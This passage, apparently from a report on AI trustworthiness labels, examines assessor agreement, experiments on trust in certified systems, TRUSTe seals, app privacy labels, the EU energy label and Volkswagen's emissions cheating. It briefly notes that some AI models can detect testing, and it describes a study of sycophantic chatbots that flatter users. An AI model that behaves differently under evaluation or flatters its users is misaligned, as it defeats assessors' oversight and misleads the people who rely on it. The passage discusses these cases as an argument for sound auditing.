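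Such differences make grades unreliable for buyers comparing products. If one assessor would give a hiring tool a B and another would give it a C, then a B on one tool and a C on its rival may reflect a difference between the assessors rather than the tools. Providers would soon learn which assessors are lenient, and careful assessors would lose business.

The aggregation rule affects how much disagreement between assessors changes the final result. Suppose a scheme has ten indicators and two assessors agree on each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. They will agree on all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If a single failed indicator fails the whole product, one disagreement can reverse the verdict. If the scheme averages ten letter grades, a one-letter disagreement on one indicator moves the average by only a tenth of a grade and usually leaves the final letter unchanged.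 Schemes with strict minimum requirements therefore need assessors who agree very closely.

A scheme could measure agreement by having two teams separately assess the same systems. The percentage of matching verdicts would not be enough. If each team passes 90 out of 100 systems, they would agree on about 82 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for chance:

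κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the teams agreed on 84 systems, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The scheme could truthfully advertise 84% agreement even though its assessors barely agreed on which systems should fail.

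## How people respond to labels on AI systems

Even a grade that every assessor would confirm is useful only if it leads people to rely more on trustworthy systems and less on untrustworthy ones. Researchers call this trust calibration. Most experiments on AI labels have instead measured whether trust rises when a label appears.

### Trust before and after a label

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. They used the Digital Trust Label, an existing label that a Swiss foundation awards to digital services. A service has to pass an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The label lasts three years, with two more audits in that time.

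Each survey participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about the label and repeated the ratings, this time after being told that the AI had earned it.

| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Before | After | Change |
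|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant. Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes from 0.27 to 0.51, which compare the average change with how much the changes varied from person to person. Trust rose by about 0.3 standard deviations of the original ratings in both kinds of scenario, which is a fairly small effect.

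This design shows that people say they would trust an AI system more after learning it has passed an audit. It can't show how much of the increase the label caused, because no group gave both ratings without seeing a label. Participants could also easily guess what the researchers expected, since the label was the only thing that had changed. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, the study can't show whether anyone trusted a system too much.

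Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could encourage "blind trust". They also read the criteria differently from the people who wrote them. For security, 11 of the 12 interviewees said the definition covered what they had in mind, but only two said so for "fair user interaction". In the survey, 81% of respondents preferred an AI with a label, but only 55% thought this label addressed their concerns about AI.

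### A badge for "trustworthy AI"

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of repeated ratings by comparing separate groups. In the first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides who gets an interview. Some saw a badge for trustworthy AI with a short explanation. A more detailed version also listed the seven requirements of the EU expert group.

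The researchers distinguished cognitive trust, such as believing that MyJob is competent, from affective trust, such as believing that it cares about the applicant's well-being. The table shows how many points each badge added on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Badge | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (128 people) | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
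| 2 (232 people) | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 (232 people) | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 (846 people) | Detailed | +0.77 | +0.99 | +0.55 |

The third experiment also included a low-stakes system that recommends music. The last row shows the figures for that system, and the effects for MyJob were not significantly different.

The effects vary a lot. The simple badge raised cognitive trust twice as much in the second experiment as in the first, although both used the same scenario. Both experiments recruited volunteers informally, mostly from Germany. The detailed badge had much smaller effects in the third experiment than in the second. The third used a much larger sample, chosen to represent the UK population, so its result of a point or less is probably the best guide to what a badge like this does.

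In the second experiment, the detailed badge raised cognitive trust by 0.55 points more than the simple one. The list of requirements helps readers understand what the badge claims, but it does not provide extra evidence that MyJob meets them. A provider could therefore gain trust by describing the same certification in more detail.

The questions were also similar to what participants had just read. In the third experiment, participants read an explanation that a panel of experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI, and then answered questions about whether the system was competent and well-meaning. Higher ratings mostly show that people believed the explanation. The comparison group read that its system had "not received a certification label", so part of the difference may be distrust of the uncertified system.

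### Seals that made little difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, though trust rose among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted verification, although they understood seals for this purpose least.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a certain property for every possible input. For example, it could show that an automated investment adviser never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who wants to avoid risk. Testing can only check this for a limited number of clients.

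Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, studied whether a formal proof persuades people. In an online study, they asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. For three groups, the adviser was a robo-advisor called FinBot. It had no quality assurance in the first group, a certificate from TÜV AI.Lab, part of a well-known German testing organisation, in the second, and a formal proof in the third. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

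| Adviser | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Among the three robo-advisors, trust fell slightly as the assurance became stronger, while investment rose. Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals may influence behaviour without people being aware of it. If so, questionnaires about trust would miss part of the seals' effect.

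But neither difference was statistically significant. People invested about €4,300 more on average with the verified robo-advisor than with the one that had no assurance, with a margin of error of roughly ±€7,600. The difference in medians looks larger, but many people chose round numbers such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices could change the median a lot. Participants were also investing imaginary money. The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest effect on investment, and it doesn't establish that trust and behaviour diverge.

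Later, the researchers told participants that after five years their adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. These results affected ratings much more than the certificate or the proof did. On a seven-point scale, participants rated successful advisers 4.91 for dependability and unsuccessful ones 3.42, even though they had read that market conditions were partly responsible. Many people apparently treat one good or bad outcome as better evidence than a proof covering every possible client.

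### Why the studies disagree

Familiarity alone does not seem to explain why some labels work better than others. A certificate from TÜV, which is famous in Germany for inspecting cars, had no significant effect on trust in FinBot, while the badge that de Almeida and colleagues invented worked well. Familiarity may still matter, since people may ignore a mark they have never seen, and Scharowski's interviewees said that wide use would make a label more convincing.

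The wording may matter more. Participants with the certified FinBot read that the certificate covered standards and processes but did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, whereas the MyJob badge came with a general claim of trustworthiness. If this explains the different results, the disclaimer on FinBot's certificate worked as intended, and people running a scheme that measures success by how much trust rises would have a reason to remove it.

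The institution that issues a label may also matter. Wischnewski and colleagues found an effect only among people who trusted the issuer, so an average across all participants could hide it. But people who trust institutions may also be more willing to trust AI, so this doesn't prove that the same label would work if a more respected institution issued it.

Some researchers explain the mixed results with the "trust tipping point", an idea from research on website seals, but they describe it differently. According to Tausch and colleagues, labels raise trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, say that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and less well at either extreme.

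In the Swiss survey, the label raised average trust by 9.1 points in high-stakes scenarios, where trust started lower, and by 6.6 points in low-stakes scenarios. This seems to support the first version, but the end of the scale can also explain the difference without a tipping point. Ratings could not exceed 100, so lower ratings had more room to rise. The increase was 18% of the 50.6 points still available in high-stakes scenarios and 20% of the 33.3 points in low-stakes scenarios.

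The other studies give the theory little support. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, people had less cognitive trust in the high-stakes system, but the badge had almost the same effect on trust as it did at lower stakes. Trust in FinBot without assurance was 3.16 out of 5, near the middle of the scale, where Fischer and colleagues' version predicts a strong effect. Tausch and colleagues' version could still be right if the tipping point is below 3.16, but researchers who set the tipping point after seeing the results could make the theory fit almost anything. A fair test would set it in advance and add the same label to systems with trust above and below it.

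### Red labels and missing labels

Unlike a badge that only successful products get, a graded label can warn people about a bad product. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested whether people use that warning. Pfeuffer showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a red, yellow or green traffic light showing how well they met the seven European requirements, and others had no label.

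Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose as the label's colour moved from red to green, and people were willing to pay more for products with a better colour. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust. People who knew more about AI responded more strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red ones less.

Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow light. This is a problem for any voluntary scheme, including VDE's A-to-G grades, because a company that expects a red light does better by not showing a label. Red lights would then disappear from shops, and the remaining labels would mostly reassure people.

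Once buyers are used to seeing labels, they might become more suspicious of systems without them. De Almeida and colleagues report that seeing a certified system lowered people's cognitive trust in an uncertified one. This puts pressure on companies that avoid assessment because their products are poor, but it also hurts careful start-ups that can't afford to be assessed. As Scharowski and colleagues point out, the absence of a voluntary label can mean either that the product failed an audit or that nobody has audited it. A public register could show which is true, or the law could make the label compulsory.

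### An energy label for AI models

Fischer and colleagues tested a label with more information. Their prototype looks like the EU energy label on a washing machine, but it describes an AI model that recognises images. It shows four measured properties:

- accuracy, or how often the model is right
- robustness against small changes to an image that are meant to mislead the model
- running time
- power use

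Each property has a coloured symbol, and a coloured scale shows the overall rating. The label therefore includes the accuracy figures that some of Scharowski's interviewees had wanted.

The researchers interviewed 16 people, of whom 11 had built or trained AI models and only one had no practical experience with AI. They first showed each person a label for MobileNetV3Small, a popular image-recognition model, and then one for an EfficientNet model for comparison. They also showed the interviewees a research paper, a blog article and other descriptions of the first model.

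Interviewees liked how quickly they could read the label. They made more than 50 remarks about how it could help with decisions, and one software developer said the other formats took too long to read. But several misunderstood the contents. One thought robustness meant the model rarely "hallucinates", or makes things up. Others did not know what a green symbol meant for their own work, since the colours compare models with one another and don't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

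The overall rating confused interviewees most because they could not see how much each property counted towards it. For example, suppose a label scores each property from 1 to 5, where 5 is best.

| | Compact model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 5 |
| Robustness | 2 | 4 |
| Running time | 5 | 2 |
| Power use | 5 | 1 |
| **Overall, equal weights** | **3.5** | **3.0** |
| **Overall, accuracy counts double** | **3.2** | **3.4** |

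The compact model ranks first if all four properties count equally, and the large model ranks first if accuracy counts twice as much as each of the others. A company that wants to run a model on battery-powered cameras could reasonably choose equal weights, and a hospital could reasonably choose to give accuracy double weight.

The software behind the label lets users change the weights, and interviewees welcomed this. Adjustable weights help buyers explore the options, but letting sellers choose the weights for a public label would be dangerous. One interviewee imagined finding out what his boss wanted, setting the weights to match and then producing the label. A public label should therefore use one fixed set of weights for all products and link to the measurements, so that buyers can apply their own weights.

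The same link could ease the conflict between simplicity and detail. Interviewees wanted a label they could read at a glance, but many also wanted definitions, test conditions or a research paper. Putting all of this on the label would make it as slow to read as the documents it summarises. One interviewee suggested adding a second page to explain the measurements, which would help engineers without slowing down customers who only want to compare products.

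A label can also change what people pay attention to. When the interviewees talked about AI in general, most of their comments on performance were about the quality of the results. When they discussed the label, they mentioned energy use as often as accuracy. Fischer and colleagues see this as a nudge towards more sustainable choices. However, the researchers had asked how important the properties on the label were, so energy was likely to come up more often.

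These interviews are better for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. The participants had volunteered for a study on AI labels, and five may have known at least one of the researchers from earlier work. The researchers were also presenting their own design, so participants may have been more polite about it. If people with this much experience misread the label, a patient or loan applicant would probably find it harder to understand.

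### Whom people want as a certifier

In the Swiss survey, 49% of participants wanted the government to award the label, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Under the EU's AI Act, however, the providers of most hiring and credit-scoring systems will assess their own products.

The professionals Fischer and colleagues interviewed were less united. An independent third party was the most popular choice, but nearly half of the interviewees worried that an authority might be biased, bribed or tricked. Some preferred open tools that would let anyone repeat the measurements. Such tools make sense for running time or power use, which an outsider can measure if the model is available, but they would not work for checking how a company handles complaints.

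Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users in a 2026 study. According to OwnYourAI's summary, *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, lay users were more positive about certification than experts and saw it as a clear sign that they could trust a system. Experts wanted to know how rigorous the certification process was. Both groups preferred independent organisations or government agencies to private companies, and both wanted stricter, mandatory certification for high-risk systems.

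Lay users preferred to have AI systems rechecked every year, as cars are, while experts wanted checks linked to updates. The experts' approach suits AI better, because a system can change many times between yearly reviews.

To prevent fake labels, experts suggested technical measures such as cryptography, while lay users emphasised strict laws and penalties. The two would work well together, since a digital signature can prove that a certifier issued a label, but a court may still have to punish a company that displays a false one.

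People's preferences are good evidence of which labels they will believe, but not of which certifiers are competent. A government agency without AI specialists could issue a popular but uninformative label. A scheme's owner therefore shouldn't treat public confidence as evidence that its assessments are sound.

### Persuasive labels and useful ones

A useful label raises trust in good systems and lowers it in bad ones. Most of these studies can't show whether a label does this or simply raises trust in every system, because they used imaginary systems whose quality did not vary. Pfeuffer showed that people respond to whether a label's colour is good or bad, which is necessary for any graded label to be useful. But she assigned the colours at random, so her study could not test whether labels led participants to trust the right systems.

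The closest test is a 2026 experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers varied whether the system was certified and whether it was reliable. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the experiment, reports that before using the system, people gave certified systems an average trust rating of 3.53 and uncertified ones 3.19. They also intended to be less vigilant with a certified system. After people had used the system, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust, and reliability mattered most. Unreliable systems disappointed people more if the systems were certified, and this disappointment reduced trust.

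This suggests that experience can correct the effect of a misleading label, but the participants had a chance to notice the system's mistakes. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that users often can't verify a system's quality even after using it, so a bad certificate on a hiring tool could mislead applicants for years.

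The certificate also led people to follow the system's correct advice more often, especially when the system was unreliable. OwnYourAI does not report whether they also followed its wrong advice more often, so we can't tell whether the certificate improved their judgement or just made them more compliant.

The experiment gave certificates to reliable and unreliable systems alike. This is a good way to study what happens when a certificate is wrong, but testing whether accurate labels lead to better decisions would require a separate experiment.

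Even an accurate warning may not change what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with the chatbot. A basic notice that it was an AI made no detectable difference. Stronger warnings, about sycophancy or its effects, lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11.

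Those changes are small, and the warnings had only a limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people. People also felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot. A researcher who had asked only about trust might have concluded that the warnings worked. Experiments on labels should therefore measure what people do as well as what they say.

A proper test of a label needs two AI systems of different quality, each shown with and without the label. Suppose people identify skin lesions correctly 70% of the time on their own, while a good AI system is right 90% of the time and a bad one 50%. Without labels, people can't tell the systems apart and follow 60% of the advice from each. The table shows invented results for two labels, a badge that both systems display and a traffic light that is green for the good system and red for the bad one.

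| Share of advice people follow | No label | Badge on both | Accurate traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system | 60% | 75% | 78% |
| Bad system | 60% | 74% | 42% |
| Average | 60% | 74.5% | 60% |
| Difference between the systems | 0 points | 1 point | 36 points |

Only the traffic light helps people tell the two systems apart (last row). The badge increases average reliance by 14.5 points, while the traffic light appears to have no effect on it, so comparing only the averages would favour the badge.

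The difference also affects how often people make the right decision. The following figures assume that people are right 70% of the time when they ignore the advice, and that they can't tell which advice is correct. Without a label, they get 82% of cases right with the good system and 58% with the bad one, an average of 70%. With the badge, they get 85% and 55.2%, an average of 70.1%, so they rely much more on AI but their decisions are barely better overall. The traffic light raises the average to 73.6%.

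However well people understand the label, its benefit depends on how often the colour is right. If assessors give one system in five the wrong colour but people respond to the colours as before, they follow 70.8% of the good system's advice and 49.2% of the bad one's. Average accuracy then falls to 72.2%. If the colours were no better than chance, the benefit would disappear.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for such an experiment. They considered both the expectations people form beforehand and the performance they then experience. In their incentivised study, 418 people in the UK each evaluated 15 skin-lesion cases with an AI system's help. The researchers varied the examples and the information about the system's limitations that participants received at the start.

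A label experiment could use a similar task, in which participants give their own answer, see the AI's advice and then decide whether to change their answer. The researchers could count separately how often participants accepted correct and incorrect advice. An independent assessor should test the systems and assign the labels, and some participants should see a system marked "not assessed". To cover systems whose mistakes users never discover, the researchers should also measure reliance without telling participants whether the advice was right.

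Such an experiment needs many participants. Suppose reliance varies between people with a standard deviation of 30 points, about as much as trust did in the Swiss survey's high-stakes scenarios. Researchers would then need about 280 people for an 80% chance of detecting that a label increases reliance by ten points, and about 1,130 for the same chance of detecting that it increases the difference in reliance between good and bad systems by ten points.

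## What happened to earlier trust labels

AI trustworthiness labels are too new to have much of a track record. Websites, phone apps, household appliances, cars and connected devices have had comparable marks or tests for longer. Some of these marks misled people for years, and others worked reasonably well.

### Website seals and adverse selection

From 1997, the American organisation TRUSTe offered privacy seals that websites could show on their registration and checkout pages. Microsoft and eBay both displayed one. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it.

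To determine which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived there. It also installed the programs it found on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman, who discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared the results with the public member lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine. His sample was about half a million of the most popular websites.

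| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. One possible explanation is that certified sites tend to be complex, and complex sites can fail an automated test in more ways. But the difference remained statistically significant when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and when he controlled for popularity.

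TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something before it got the seal.

TRUSTe could also reasonably have objected to what Edelman measured, because its website seal did not restrict spyware or the number of emails a site could send. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a single address registered there received 485 emails a week. Such a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that users don't study the rules but take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. The Swiss interviewees misread "fair user interaction" on the Digital Trust Label, which suggests that he is right about this.

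Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, meaning that the sites that least deserve a seal are the most likely to seek and get one. Suppose a market has 900 careful AI providers and 100 careless ones. Only 10% of the careful providers apply for a label, because many already have a good reputation. Careless providers have more to gain from looking trustworthy, so 60% of them apply. The assessor therefore receives 90 careful and 60 careless applicants. The table shows what happens if every careful applicant passes.

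| Assessor | Careless providers with the label | Careless share among labelled providers | Careless share among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everyone | 60 | 40% | 4.7% |
| Rejects 80% of careless applicants | 12 | 11.8% | 9.8% |
| Rejects 90% of careless applicants | 6 | 6.3% | 10.4% |

Even the assessor who catches 80% of careless applicants produces a label that misleads buyers. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that, in general, a certificate is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. In the example, 10% of careful providers get the label, so fewer than 10% of careless ones may get it. Since 60% of careless providers apply, the assessor has to reject more than five out of six of those applicants. TRUSTe's seal did not meet Edelman's condition, since 0.17% of the trustworthy sites in his data had it, compared with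 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

The example also shows why TRUSTe's 12% rejection rate doesn't establish that its labels were reliable. An assessor that rejected 12% of the 150 applicants, and rejected only careless ones, would still give 42 of its 132 labels to careless providers.

In theory, users should eventually notice that a seal is worthless and ignore it, and then no site would pay for it. Edelman suggests that this takes a long time because many users learn slowly. TRUSTe started with reputable members, and sites that joined later could profit from the reputation those members had given the seal. His historical figures fit this account. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but the untrustworthy share rose to 1.8% in January 2000, 2.6% in January 2002 and 3.4% in January 2006. For these figures, he assumed that a site's behaviour never changed, because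 SiteAdvisor had tested the sites only recently.

TRUSTe also had little financial reason to be strict. Members paid it up to $7,999 a year, and it earned no certification fee from applicants it rejected. Edelman cites a report that it revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members were less likely than the average site to be untrustworthy, but with only three untrustworthy sites among 287, the difference was not statistically significant. Its checks were also slow, and applicants had to queue. It had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the privacy programme to new applicants. An AI label with rigorous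 assessments could easily end up the same way.

Adverse selection threatens any voluntary AI label with lenient assessments, and self-assessment is the most lenient kind. It threatens the CE mark less, because providers of high-risk systems have to take part. A long technical assessment might also deter careless providers, although it could deter careful start-ups too. SiteAdvisor could test half a million websites from outside, but nobody can do the same with hiring tools that run inside companies. A misleading AI label might therefore last longer than TRUSTe's did before anyone produced figures like Edelman's.

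### Yearly checks that never took place

A seal can also mislead if nobody has reviewed its holder for years. TRUSTe's rules required every member to be recertified every year. Reviewers were supposed to look for changes such as new advertising tracking, a new owner or a different business model. Visitors could click on the seal to see its validity date.

In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, accused TRUSTe of breaking this promise. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, TRUSTe skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013.

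The complaint also suggests that some of the reviews TRUSTe did conduct were superficial. Checking clients' privacy policies was a central part of the job, but after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008, it kept recertifying clients whose policies still called it a non-profit. Some policies did so until autumn 2013.

TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). In March 2015, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that prohibited TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. That would hardly deter a company that charged some members thousands of dollars a year.

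Two years later, TRUSTe settled another case, with New York's attorney general. The FTC had approved TRUSTe to run a programme that let websites show they complied with the US law on children's online privacy. According to the law firm Hunton, TRUSTe had allegedly failed to scan "most or all" of 32 customers' websites for tracking software on their children's pages. Official approval, which accreditation also gives a certifier, evidently did not guarantee that TRUSTe ran its own tests.

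Edelman proposed two remedies. Certifiers could be held liable for negligently certifying untrustworthy sites, and regulators could publish users' complaints about certified sites. Both would suit AI labels. A digital label could also turn grey automatically on its expiry date unless the assessor has uploaded a new report, so everyone could see that a review had been missed.

The FTC's case was fairly simple because TRUSTe had promised a review every year, and anyone with access to its records could count the missed reviews. AI labels that lapse after significant changes, as results under the MISSION KI standard do, would be harder to police because a regulator would first have to prove that a change was significant. A scheme could avoid this problem by requiring both a yearly check and a new assessment after significant changes.

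### App privacy labels that developers fill in themselves

TRUSTe at least promised to check its members' practices. Apple's privacy labels, launched in December 2020, and Google's Data Safety section, required since July 2022, rely on app developers' own declarations. A developer fills in a form about the data the app collects, such as location or contacts, and the app store shows users a summary.

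In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) compared Apple's labels with what apps actually did. Their software operated each app on an iPhone for about three minutes, recorded the data it sent over the internet, and inferred what the data was for. Of 5,102 apps, 3,423 (67%) had an inaccurate label. Most of these apps left out data they collected, and 1,628 gave a wrong purpose. For instance, 347 developers declared that their app needed data to function, but used it for advertising.

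The 67% is not an estimate for the whole App Store, because the researchers looked for apps that handled sensitive data or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies. But their software missed about four in ten of the problems that human testers found in a smaller sample, so some of the apps that passed probably had inaccurate labels too.

Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024), in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, tested almost 5,000 Android apps against their Google labels and found discrepancies in 81%. About 69% did not fully disclose the data they collected, and 43% the data they shared. But Google's generous exceptions let developers leave out data that they process only briefly, pass to a service provider, or share after the user has agreed in the app. Arkalakis and colleagues counted any undeclared access or sharing as a discrepancy, so some of the 81% may have followed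 Google's rules. This makes little difference to users, since the label leaves out the data either way.

The problem persists. Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026), in *AVP-Inspect*, built a device that operates Apple's Vision Pro headset automatically, and found undisclosed data flows in 188 of 324 apps. Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026), in *PrivPRISM*, compared Google's labels for popular games with the games' privacy policies, and Khatun, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, made the same comparison for apps of many kinds. Such comparisons can reveal contradictions but cannot show which document is right.

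| Study | Labels | Compared with | Apps | Apps with a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Apple | Data sent | 5,102 | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Google | Data accessed and sent | Almost 5,000 | 81% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Apple (also policies and technical declarations) | Data sent | 324 | 58% |
| Silva and colleagues | Google | Privacy policies | 7,770 games | 53% |
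| Khatun and colleagues | Google | Privacy policies | 6,051 | Over 90% |

The last column makes the labels look worse than they are, because a single error is enough for an app to count. Khatun and colleagues examined 28 declarations per app, covering the collection and sharing of 14 kinds of data. If each declaration had an independent 8% chance of being wrong, 90% of apps would have at least one error. About a third of the declarations actually disagreed with the privacy policy, which is still a high rate. Silva and colleagues also analysed the games' code and found that the labels disclosed only 36.4% of the sensitive data that the games could access, while the privacy policies, which few people read, disclosed 66.8%.

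Some developers have a motive to under-report the data their apps collect. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research in which disclosing sensitive data on a privacy label reduced demand for the app. But dishonesty can't explain every inaccurate label, because developers also err by over-reporting. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined 70 Google labels and classified 13% as under-reporting and 11% as over-reporting, for example by declaring every type of data. Declaring everything protects a developer from accusations of hiding something, but the label no longer helps users choose. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023), for which researchers contacted more than 3,500 developers, found that over-reporting persisted ten months after Google's deadline.

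Software from other companies causes many of the errors in these labels. Most developers build their apps partly from ready-made components for advertising, analytics or notifications, and may not know what data these collect. Some suppliers publish guides for filling in the label. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 of these guides against the components' behaviour and found that 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. The guide for one analytics component did not mention location, although the component collected precise locations from 76 apps.

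The same problem could affect AI labels, because AI products also contain other companies' models and data. VDE's specification lets the maker of a finished product adopt a supplier's grades without rechecking them. If AI suppliers describe their components as badly as these 14 did, their errors will spread to every product that uses the components.

AI labels may be easier for authorities to check than app labels were, but harder for outsiders. Providers of high-risk AI in the EU will have to keep technical documentation that authorities can inspect, whereas Apple stated that it had not verified developers' answers. Xiao and colleagues, however, needed only about three minutes to test an app from outside, and anyone with the right equipment can find out whether a phone sends its location to an advertiser. To check a claim that a hiring tool is fair, an outsider would need access to the tool,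 data on many applicants and an agreed definition of fairness.

### The energy label's crowded top classes

The EU energy label, which VDE's letter grades imitate, also relies on manufacturers to test their own appliances and declare the class. National authorities check samples later. The European Commission has estimated that 10% to 25% of products do not comply with the labelling rules. That failure rate is significant but compares well with the app labels, probably partly because an authority or a competitor can buy a refrigerator and check its label with a meter.

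In a 2019 EU survey, 93% of respondents recognised the EU energy label, and 79% said it had influenced their choice of appliance. Sales also shifted to higher efficiency classes. In 2006, about two-thirds of the refrigerators and washing machines sold in the EU were in class A. By 2017, more than 90% were in A+, A++ or A+++, which the EU had added above A.

The label only partly explains this. People tend to overstate how carefully they choose, and EU efficiency rules were removing the worst appliances from the market during the same period. Since 2012, most new refrigerators had needed at least an A+ to be sold, so the high share rated A+ or better in 2017 partly reflects a legal minimum. The label and the minimum probably work best together, since the label helps the best products sell while the minimum keeps the worst off the market.

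The scale gradually became misleading as appliances improved. As more models reached A, the EU added A+ and A++, and later A+++, instead of moving the boundaries between grades. A shopper could reasonably think a refrigerator rated A+ was excellent, when it was among the least efficient models that shops could legally sell.

In March 2021, the EU returned to an A to G scale for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions. A refrigerator rated A+++ could drop to C or D with no change in its electricity use. Under the law behind the change, class A is meant to be empty at first, so that manufacturers have something to work towards, and demanding enough that most models will need at least ten years to reach it. The scale is due for review when an estimated 30% of the products sold are in class A, or 50% are in A and B together.

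An A shows where a product falls on a scale set at a particular time. AI labels will go out of date sooner than refrigerator labels, because AI improves much faster. Suppose a label gives chatbots an A if they resist 90% of a set of known attacks. Within two years, most chatbots might earn an A, even though attackers have moved on to other methods. An AI label should show the year of its scale, and its owner should decide in advance when to revise the scale, as the EU has done with its 30% and 50% limits.

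Revising the scale would also be harder for AI. Energy use has an agreed unit, so anyone who knows an appliance's consumption under the current test method can work out its class on a new scale. Grades that depend on error rates or response times could be converted in a similar way if the label's owner keeps the measurements. A fairness grade of B under VDE's specification is not based on such a measurement, so if the scheme's owner made the questions stricter, an assessor would have to question each developer again.

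Another weakness of documentation grades is that a provider can raise them by hiring someone to write documents, without improving the system. An appliance manufacturer, by contrast, can move from B to A on the energy label only by making an appliance that uses less electricity under test conditions. If many systems reach the top documentation grade, the systems may have improved, or providers may only have learned what assessors want to read.

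### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Even a measurement in agreed units can be worthless if the product behaves differently during the test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. During the test, the software switched on the full emission controls. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

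Researchers had exposed the problem by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. AI assessors can similarly sample a system's decisions in real use, where the provider can't predict which cases they will choose. This is especially important because some AI models can detect when someone is testing them.

The analogy with Volkswagen is imperfect because its engineers wrote the software to cheat, whereas an AI provider can get misleading results without intending to. For example, if a team adjusts its model after every run of the same public test, the model may do well on that test and worse elsewhere. Laws against fraud would do little to prevent this, but using new test cases for each assessment would help.

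### Security labels for connected devices

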